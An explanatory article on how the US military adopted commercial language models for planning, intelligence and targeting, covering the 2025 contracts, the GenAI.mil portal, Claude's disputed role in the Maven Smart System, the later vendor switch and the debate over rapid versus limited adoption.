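# Large Language Models in Military Planning and Intelligence Work: Early Failures, Data Poisoning and Opacity

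## How commercial language models entered military planning and intelligence

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers a prompt by predicting what text should follow. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best-known products built on these models. Since 2025 the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has brought models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI into planning staffs, intelligence work and the software it uses to choose targets for air strikes.

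Officials, officers and researchers disagree about how far the armed forces should adopt language models. Some want to adopt them as fast as possible because they fear rivals will do so first. Others would restrict them to limited staff work under close supervision. A third group wants proof that a model is dependable for each use before anyone relies on it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument because the department keeps much of its use of the models secret. Public information comes largely from press briefings, anonymous officials and heavily redacted contract documents.

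### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the string and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it: P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Training adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model assigns high probability to real text. The vendor (the company that trains and supplies the model) then trains it further on sample answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

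The model does not look up facts during this procedure. What it has learned about a missile's range, for example, is spread across its parameters and mixed with everything else. When it has learned little about a subject, the most probable continuation can still be a precise, fluent figure that is wrong. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Because the procedure involves randomness, the same question asked twice may also produce two different answers.

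A vendor's training text also contains no classified reports and nothing written after training ended. Retrieval supplies this missing material. The software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and pastes them into the prompt above the question. The model then uses those passages to write its answer. This makes answers more current and lets a reader check them against the documents, but it also makes them dependent on the collection. If the closest passage is ten years out of date, the answer probably will be too, and the model can still misinterpret a passage that is accurate and current.

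Vendors also increasingly sell agents, which are language models running in a loop with other software. The model outputs a proposed step, such as a database search. A program then carries out the step, and the result goes into the prompt for the next round.

### How staffs plan and how analysts report

A military staff turns a commander's guidance into orders. US joint doctrine breaks this work into seven steps. After the staff receives a task, it analyses the mission by listing known facts, assumptions, limits and what the force must achieve. It then develops several courses of action, which are alternative ways of carrying out the mission. Each must be feasible with the available forces and differ in substance from the others, so that the commander has a real choice. The staff plays each course of action through against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and presents them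 to the commander. After the commander chooses a course of action, the staff writes the plan.

A campaign plan is the same kind of product on a larger scale. It links many operations over months or years to one strategic aim, so it depends on a chain of assumptions about what each operation will lead to. Most of the work is reading and writing under time pressure, and planners must keep dozens of documents consistent with one another. Language models are attractive for this work because they read and write quickly. But a wrong assumption made during mission analysis carries into every later step, and it may look like settled fact by the time the plan is complete.

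Intelligence work has a similar chain. A commander or policymaker asks a question, and agencies collect material that might answer it, such as satellite images, intercepted communications, reports from human sources and public posts. Specialists make the material usable by translating speech or identifying the vehicles in a picture. Analysts compare the pieces, judge how far to trust each source and write a report. US analytic standards require them to describe the quality of their sources and state how confident they are. A summary that leaves out the note that an agent has been wrong before is shorter and reads better, but it is less useful because readers need that note to judge the agent's claim.

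### The contracts of July 2025

Claude was the first commercial language model to run on classified systems, and it long remained the only one publicly known to do so. Anthropic met the Defense Department's requirements for classified work in late 2024, before any other AI company, according to Scientific American.

A broader effort began on 14 July 2025, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The announcement listed agents as one of the aims but gave few details of what the companies would build. A year later, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reporters obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the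 Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes them.

Under these contracts, the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four contracts shared language describing future rounds of refinement of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis of the tools the department now runs on its classified networks.

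The companies sold advice along with software, through an information-sharing provision in all four contracts. The department may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its strategy, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises that simulate crises. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI. The companies are also to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, described this arrangement to The Intercept as a conflict of interest.

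Later amendments added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions. One legible addition, in an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. The papers are good evidence of what the department wanted and what the companies agreed to do, but not of which prototypes worked or which planning staffs adopted them.

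### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the most widely used of the department's systems, is a web portal to commercial language models for unclassified work. It is open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It went live on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Some staff learned of it from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI".

On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its AI portal, GenAI.mil, alongside Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to launch there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). All three products are authorized at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. That authorization does not cover classified data,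 which normally includes plans for real operations.

It is ordinarily used for paperwork. The department described the ChatGPT version as helping with document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with the project at OpenAI gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. For Grok, the department's examples were supply-chain management and market research by purchasing staff. OpenAI's version keeps users' data inside the government's environment, and the company does not train its models on that data.

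Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that, by the department's count, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users at the end of August 2026, out of a workforce of about 3 million. That is very fast adoption for government software. But the count could include people who logged in once in December as well as people who draft every memo there, so it is weak evidence of how much work has changed.

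Officials with access gave mixed accounts in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). One had told subordinates to run every product through AI before bringing it in. Another, who pays for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. This official complained about the portal rather than the models, saying it had no connection to email, no way for other programs to call the models, and no means of building agents. Experiences with building agents evidently vary, because in July the portal's staff were in Hawaii teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build them.

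### The Maven Smart System and the model's place in it

The military use of language models that has drawn the most attention takes place on classified networks, in software older than ChatGPT. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to sort drone footage with computer vision, because the footage was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google did the early work and withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments, took over and extended the project into what is now the Maven Smart System. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered its transfer to CDAO, a step towards making it a program with a lasting budget line.

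Maven is a collection of parts. Some correspond to staff functions, such as command and control, target intelligence and the assessment of bomb damage. Others are specialised AI models, for instance one that detects objects in satellite images. The system draws on radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other sources, and combines them into one map of the battlefield. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, its core functions are to generate targets, to match munitions to them and to assess the damage after a strike. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.)

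These functions fit into a targeting process that Defense One sets out, following the journalist Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

1. A commander asks for options in a given scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, together with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions.
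4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes.
5. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations directorate turns the plan into orders for air units.

Maven clearly applies to the second and third steps. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, claimed at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and weapons. He said commanders once had to consult "eight or nine systems" and now do it all in one. Stanley is the system's official sponsor and was speaking at its maker's event, so his account describes what the software is for more than how staffs use it. Defense Department policy still requires a human to select every target.

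Claude's role in military planning and intelligence became a pressing question after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and a US missile hit a girls' school that day. Published accounts of that role differ.

Klare writes that Claude "merged" with Maven in late 2024, allowing commanders to request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the combined system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Central Command had used Claude in the Iran campaign for purposes including "target identification", according to The Intercept.

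Defense One describes a much smaller role for Claude. According to its account, Claude was an add-on that made no targeting recommendations itself, but helped Maven's other modules and models work together and gave operators a sophisticated interface that simplified their job. The account is based partly on the system's history, since the components that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and Palantir's platform already gave users access to other AI models before Claude arrived on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, similarly told Scientific American that the chatbot sits "on top" of existing software, appears only in certain places and has no connection to weapons.

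Neither account rests on published technical documents. Klare writes that the combined system ranked targets, but he cites no official for this and does not specify which component did the ranking. Defense One writes that Claude "appears" to be an add-on. Its evidence shows that Maven could run without Claude, but not that Claude did nothing important while it was there. Kahn's point about weapons settles whether the model could fire anything, but few people had alleged that it could.

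The two accounts may also be closer than they look. If an officer asks for the ten most important missile batteries in a district, an interface has to turn the request into a database query, decide what "important" means if the officer has not said, and write up the results. Older components would have found every battery on the list, but the language model would still have influenced which ten the officer saw. The safest reading of the evidence is that Claude served as an interface between Maven's data and its users, that it helped produce lists of targets, and that nobody outside the program can say how far it determined their order.

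### The change of vendors

In the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models unless the contract barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

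The armed services moved at different speeds. By 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel had told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Central Command, which was in the middle of a war, kept using Claude.

The department was already arranging replacements. On 27 February, OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks that amended its 2025 contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a current dispute over a clause on "minimal refusal rates" in the contract's earlier version. Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements, and on 1 May the department announced a wider set of deals for its classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA,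 OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The German broadcaster DW counted seven, without Oracle.

The eight companies include NVIDIA, best known for chips; Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which chiefly rent out computing; and Reflection, a start-up that makes openly available models, so the deals do not cover eight rival chatbots. The announcement, as quoted in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, committed the tools to "lawful operational use". Warren complained that the department had released almost nothing about the terms.

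On 10 September, just after the six months ended, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude. He said all the work on Maven and other Palantir software had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, Michael also called it a mistake to have depended on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading vendor changes from month to month. By the same account, Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

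The 90% is one official's estimate, and Michael did not explain what it was a percentage of. The official who described users' preferences was defending the switch and gave no test results. If Palantir could swap the language model during a war and keep the system running, Defense One was right that Maven did not need Claude in particular. Findings about how Claude behaved in Maven during the first weeks of the Iran war may also not hold for the models there now, because different models can produce different answers from the same prompt and documents.

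Court rulings have not restored the department's use of Claude. The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company in one case. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael had forecast that the last tenth of the work would be finished by the end of September, but the September figures cannot show whether the department met that date.

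### Other armed forces

The public record outside the United States is thinner and often fails to separate language models from other kinds of AI. *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports that US technology companies quietly helped the Israeli military track targets during its wars in Gaza and Lebanon. Civilian deaths rose steeply over the same period, raising fears that the tools had contributed. Defense One reports that Israel's forces are even more prone than American ones to produce targets faster than people can verify them, but it gives no figures. Both reports concern AI in targeting generally, and neither establishes what part language models played. NATO has also begun working with OpenAI, a Defense Department vendor. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and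 deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise in November 2026.

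## The case for rapid adoption

The most prominent defenders of rapid adoption are Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who ran the US air campaign against Iran. Their case has five premises:

1. The side that decides and acts faster gains an advantage.
2. Language models and other AI tools do hours of staff work in seconds.
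3. Rivals will adopt the tools whatever the United States does.
4. People still make the decisions, which keeps the danger tolerable.
5. Staffs learn a tool's limits only by using it.

If all five claims are true, each month of delay gives up an advantage and adds little safety. Officials have argued for them in speeches and testimony, and two documents from the first half of 2026 turn much of the argument into orders.

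### What the strategy and the memorandum order

The Department of War's (2026) AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January, is a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts it as the third such strategy in four years. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells the department that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what a model does and what people intend. He gives no estimate of either risk. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he promised a "wartime approach to people and policies" that block progress.

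In the best-known provision, Hegseth directed CDAO, the department's AI office, to arrange deliveries with vendors so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The order is to build the ability to deploy that fast, and it does not oblige every command to change models each month. It also does not mention any test that a model must pass in those 30 days.

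Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Michael. The board can waive "non-statutory" requirements, which are rules the department wrote for itself, but not acts of Congress. The strategy's list of obstacles includes testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, discusses the 30-day rule alongside binding provisions in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Michael receives monthly reports on how fast the main projects are moving and also runs the board that can lift rules slowing them down.

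Of these seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network is the closest to staff planning. It is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate initial versions of all seven projects within six months, by 9 July 2026. CDAO ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

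President Trump signed the second document on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), known as Memorandum 11, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Defense Department. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. He set the same deadline for standard testing methods and a training curriculum. Agencies must also ensure that no vendor can disable or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

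The memorandum therefore calls for more assurance than its reputation suggests. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it mandates deploying new models within a month, but its published text contains no such rule. The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's strategy, so a later secretary could drop it with another memorandum.

### Speed as an advantage

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, argued for faster decisions at a forum transcribed in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). He divided risk into the chance that a mission fails and the people, capability, money and time it uses up. Faster decisions, he said, reduce the second risk by helping a commander put the right force on the right target.

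Speed also lets a staff read material it would otherwise ignore. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. Without a machine's summary, an overloaded intelligence section may have no summary of such material.

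Critics mostly accept that speed has value but question what an armed force gives up for it. A commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London agrees that AI gave Cooper a tempo advantage, but asks when human judgement takes place in such a fast process. Faster targeting can also outpace other parts of a campaign. Project Maven puts its latest targeting pace at 5,000 targets in a day, according to Kane and Chaudhry, while US forces struck an average of about 340 a day in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, acknowledged in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that the war had shown a need to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

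In response, Stanley's office is adding supply, readiness and budget data to the Maven Smart System so that staffs can see whether they can sustain a plan before they adopt it. He also calls existing methods "the most risky course of action".

### What the Iran figures measure

In a video released on 11 March 2026, Cooper said AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days, DefenseScoop reported. In *Written Statement for the Record*, given to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley (2026) wrote that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronize targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". These could both be true of different tasks, since searching data may take seconds while getting units, lawyers and commanders to agree takes hours. Neither man published the measurements behind his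 numbers.

Michael's main example comes from office work. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he described staff loading their papers into the portal and having it draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He did not say whether the five hours included checking the draft against the papers.

Supporters most often cite the scale of the bombing. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Cooper described as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The total had passed 5,500 by 11 March and reached 13,000 after 38 days. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users.

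These strike counts show that the targeting system as a whole could sustain a very high output, which is a real achievement for a military staff, but not how many of the targets matched their descriptions in the database. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, Klare reports, but the *New York Times* and others documented destroyed civilian facilities. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Defense Department declined to give specific examples of what its AI tools had produced in the war. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, Kane and Chaudhry note, date from 2024 and are for object recognition.

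The comparison with 2003 is also inexact because aircraft, munitions and intelligence have all changed since then. A staff can prepare the first day's targets over months of peacetime, and the daily average for the whole campaign was about a third of the first day's total. The first day's total is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI helped staffs find new targets during the war.

The language models' contribution is even harder to determine. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize the first day's 1,000 targets. But in a court declaration described in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in the first four days, a period that includes the first day. He did not explain how operators had used it. The Justice Department filed the declaration to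 help defeat a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies Grok's data centers, so the government had a reason to stress the model's importance. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarizing intelligence reports, a more modest role than the one Kane and Chaudhry describe.

An older result suggests that much of the gain came from other software. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people, where the same work had taken 2,000 in 2003. Their source for the comparison dates from August 2024, a few months before Claude was added to Maven. Supporters can fairly reply that a commander needs the whole system to work, whichever component produces the gain. That is a good argument for keeping Maven, but a much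 weaker one for rushing language models into campaign planning, where a staff would rely on the model itself for text and judgement.

### The race with China

At the Reagan forum, Michael argued that the United States leads in AI because it has the best companies and the most advanced chips, but he worried that China's government can set a national priority from the top and connect its data more quickly. Stanley has since called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for a slowdown in AI development (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that adversaries are building weapons that would detect movement and fire automatically.

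US experts put the American lead at roughly six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). That estimate compares each country's best models, but a military can have excellent models and use them badly. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, so fielding the newest system first may bring little advantage. If a rival makes the mistake of adopting an unreliable planning tool, the United States need not do the same.

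It is also uncertain whether China will reject all limits. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that Beijing seemed more willing to discuss AI than nuclear arms or missile defence. But nobody has worked out how an arms control agreement for AI would operate, and Paparo has to plan for the Chinese forces he may face in the meantime. The premise is sound enough to justify serious work on military AI, but it does not settle how much testing should come before use.

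### Human decisions

Cooper said in his March video that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Memorandum 11 likewise keeps commanders responsible. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that AI should support the kill chain but not control it.

Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if officers rely on the machine's output. Stanley replied, according to Breaking Defense, that people and machines both make mistakes when they work alone, and that each can catch the other's. Whether they do so at wartime speed has to be tested, and strike counts do not measure it.

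Michael has gone further than Cooper. In June he said that a specialist group still draws up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to strike, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces. His account is reassuring about human control, but it undercuts supporters' claims about tempo. If people chose the targets without AI, the software helped only to schedule and coordinate the strikes, and the accounts in which Claude generated 1,000 targets are wrong.

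### Learning by use

Hegseth's strategy calls for giving operators tools and gathering feedback "within days not years". CSET's researchers similarly recommend using decision-support software in command centers during real operations, partly to build a community of experienced users. The official who makes subordinates run every product through AI told Vincent that the rule exists partly "to force that learning, because it's a different skill".

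An early experiment supports rapid adoption. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes giving students at a Marine Corps planning school a language model called Hermes, loaded with doctrine, academic work and public intelligence. The team trained the students, recorded their questions and discussed the results with them. Hermes was good at questions about enemy doctrine, while language models of that time tended to struggle with distances and counting. A planner could not easily have guessed this from a product description. Hermes is now obsolete, and Tadross worked for Scale AI, which built it, but the method is still sound.

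It worked because the setting was a classroom, where instructors knew the subject and no one acted on a wrong answer. In a real headquarters, no one may ever notice that a summary left out an important warning, and the reader will see only that the tool is fast. Frequent updates make this worse because staff may have to start learning again with each new model. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that when no one has worked out how a model fails, operators come to distrust it and then work around it.

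Supporters answer critics by pointing to training. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses on GenAI.mil, according to Michael, and there was a waiting list. The portal had 1.5 million users at the time, so about 3% had signed up.

### How fast adoption has gone

An anonymous official told the *New York Times*, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the department had integrated a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil almost nine months after officials had said the two would soon follow Gemini. The 30-day rule is evidently easier to meet when a vendor updates a product already in service. Stanley said in September that, for new systems, the time from a call for proposals to permission to run on the network "could be 18 months".

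The department also missed the July deadline for demonstrating the seven pace-setting projects and had said nothing about their status, Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August. They did not specify which projects fell short. One of the seven, GenAI.mil, was plainly in use by then, but without a status update, outsiders have no evidence that Agent Network has produced anything a planning staff can use.

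GenAI.mil is growing quickly. Graham reports that more than 2 million people used it in one week in September, which is better evidence of regular use than the August count. The quality of their work is unknown. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that by June the department had disclosed no error rates or accuracy measures for the portal.

Officials who use the government versions have acknowledged their limits. The one who complained about the portal's missing connections told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". CSET's researchers studied ammunition supply and the planning of daily air missions, and found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Waiving a test requirement would fix neither problem. Hegseth's strategy does address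 access by requiring anyone who refuses CDAO's request for data to justify the refusal within seven days. That can give the AI office access to the files, but someone still has to convert them into data that software can use.

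## The case for language models as limited staff aids

Some officers who use language models in real planning favour a limited role for them, rather than the fastest possible adoption or a halt until testing is complete. They value the models for reading, summarising, drafting and rearranging material, but want people to make the choices that set a plan's direction. Defenders of rapid adoption also promise that humans will decide, but these officers ask more of the staff, who must find where a model's draft fails and show the commander.

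The most detailed public account of this approach is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026). Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, the headquarters for American troops there, wrote it in a personal capacity.

### Campaign planning at US Forces Japan

The command was planning its own transformation, and its planners used language models in their ordinary drafting and revising instead of running a separate trial. They worked mostly on classified networks, where they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System. They also experimented with Ask Sage, a service that offers models from several vendors, including OpenAI.

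The planners used the models to draft frames for the campaign. A frame defines the command's roles, missions and functions so that planners can sort tasks and objectives under them. Doctrine assumes that one main purpose can organise a frame, but US Forces Japan has several. It keeps forces ready, manages the alliance with Japan, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy, often at the same time. These responsibilities rest on different authorities, and each has its own measure of success.

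The models produced one frame after another, each with neatly sorted tasks, grouped objectives and a plausible explanation. Each failed in a different place, usually because it treated one of the command's roles as secondary to another. Denzel does not publish the drafts, but two hypothetical frames illustrate the problem. A frame that put readiness for war first would treat work with Japanese ministries as support for operations, which misdescribes much of what the headquarters does. A frame that put the alliance first would treat readiness as just another subject to discuss with Tokyo. Either would read well, and a planner who saw only one might not notice the distortion.

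Because new drafts took so little effort, the planners could compare competing frames and see where each failed and why. They concluded that searching for a single frame was a mistake, because the command works at the policy, strategic and tactical levels at once and no single hierarchy fits all three. They therefore recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions, and live with the inconsistency between them, instead of adopting one best frame or choosing among the leading ones. According to Denzel, this let the commander set priorities within each role independently, while the headquarters coordinated the three.

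Denzel argues that better data, tighter prompts or more drafting would not have fixed the frames. Those remedies help a model find what is already in the documents, but the documents do not settle which objective should take priority when forces, money or political capital run short. Someone with authority has to decide that and answer for the result. Because a campaign unfolds under uncertainty, nobody can prove beforehand that the decision is right. More analysis adds detail to each option but does not determine which one should take priority.

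Denzel's argument is strong on responsibility but weaker on advice. A model cannot be held responsible for putting the alliance ahead of readiness, but it could recommend doing so and give reasons, as a human staff officer might. Denzel shows that such a recommendation would not be a finding from the data, but he does not show that it would be a bad one. His observation that models play down conflicts is also based on particular products, chiefly a Claude model that the department says Maven no longer uses. No second team worked on the problem without a model, so it is impossible to tell whether experienced planners would have reached the three-role answer as quickly on their own.

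### Plausible plans without priorities

Denzel worries most about a plan with no visible flaws. Its objectives carry equal weight, its lines of effort balance one another and its task list covers everything. A staff can brief such a plan to a commander before anyone has decided what should take priority.

Suppose a plan gives equal priority to defending air bases, reassuring an ally and protecting supply ports, but the force has enough air-defence batteries for only one of them. Whoever allocates the batteries must either make the commander's choice or spread them so thinly that they protect nothing well.

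Denzel acknowledges that human staffs wrote balanced plans long before language models. But drafting used to be slow, which forced planners to dwell on the hard issues, and a model removes that delay. He writes that AI raises the floor, because any staff can now produce adequate work, but also "collapses the median", because adequate work takes so little effort that real insight is hard by comparison. He has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendations as if they could replace a decision. He thinks reminding them that judgement cannot be automated does little good, because they can repeat the phrase and carry on as before.

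Denzel proposes a practice that others can audit, in which planners would show the commander several frames from the model and an analysis of where each one fails. The commander would then name the dominant objective and the risks to accept. The resulting plan would be less comfortable, because it openly gives up some objectives and makes a bad outcome easier to trace to the person who chose. The practice also takes time, so he concludes that when drafting gets faster, staffs should take more time over the choices.

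Denzel's own case does not fit this advice well. The planners in Japan recommended three roles without ranking them, and a sceptic could call that another balanced structure that postpones the choice. Denzel answers that the commander accepted the inconsistency openly and could still set priorities within each role. That works as long as the roles do not compete for the same people and money. If a crisis forced a choice between readiness and diplomacy, someone would still have to rank the roles.

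### Early analysis and unfamiliar subjects

Officers in training have also found the models more useful for some parts of planning than for others. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe the 2024–25 academic year at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where one taught and the other studied. The college ran five planning exercises, and a few students had access to a language model tool in four of them. The evidence comes from student surveys and the vendor's record of how often students used the tool.

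Students used the tool most during mission analysis, when a team gathers ideas before sorting them, and less in later steps. Those who kept using it rated its later answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students, a self-selected group, got better results by persisting. Students who were getting poor answers may also have stopped using it, which would raise the average rating even if the answers did not improve.

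Students also used the tool more outside their own fields. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner, because he expected it to be better on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the advanced parts of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties, felt little need for the tool and often found its answers redundant. Others were eager to use it but did not know how to get useful results from it, and members of small groups tended to ask one another instead.

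This is a reasonable way to learn, but it is poorly suited to catching errors. An artillery officer filling a logistics post may miss an implausible fuel figure that a logistician could spot. Chapa and Cantu recommend templates and checkpoints that require teams to bring AI output into mission analysis, the comparison of options and risk assessment. They do not want the tool to have a smaller role. The college judged success by whether students wrestled with a new tool, not by whether their plans were flawless, so its experience cannot show that the tool improved the plans.

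A newer benchmark, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), tests mission analysis, the step that the students favoured. It gave twenty language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory staff documents. For each crisis, the models had to write a mission analysis brief of no more than 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by experts. Most items were points that a sound brief should contain, and the rest were mistakes that it should avoid. In a check against four trained planners, the grading model's agreement with them was only moderate, about the same as their agreement with one another.

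Each required point carries a weight of 9, 5 or 2, according to its importance, and each wrong move costs 5 or 9:

Score = (weights of required points met − weights of wrong moves made) ÷ (total weight of all required points)

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.57, where a perfect brief scores 1. Across the main test, models made 58% of the required points when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer a judgement that no document contained. They were especially weak at listing what the commander would need to know before deciding, at 31%.

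At least 60% of the missed points were omissions. In a scenario about Cuba, the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 reduced them to "willing regional partners". The phrase doesn't look like an error, but a planner could not use it to decide whom to call. Each brief also made three to five of the listed mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

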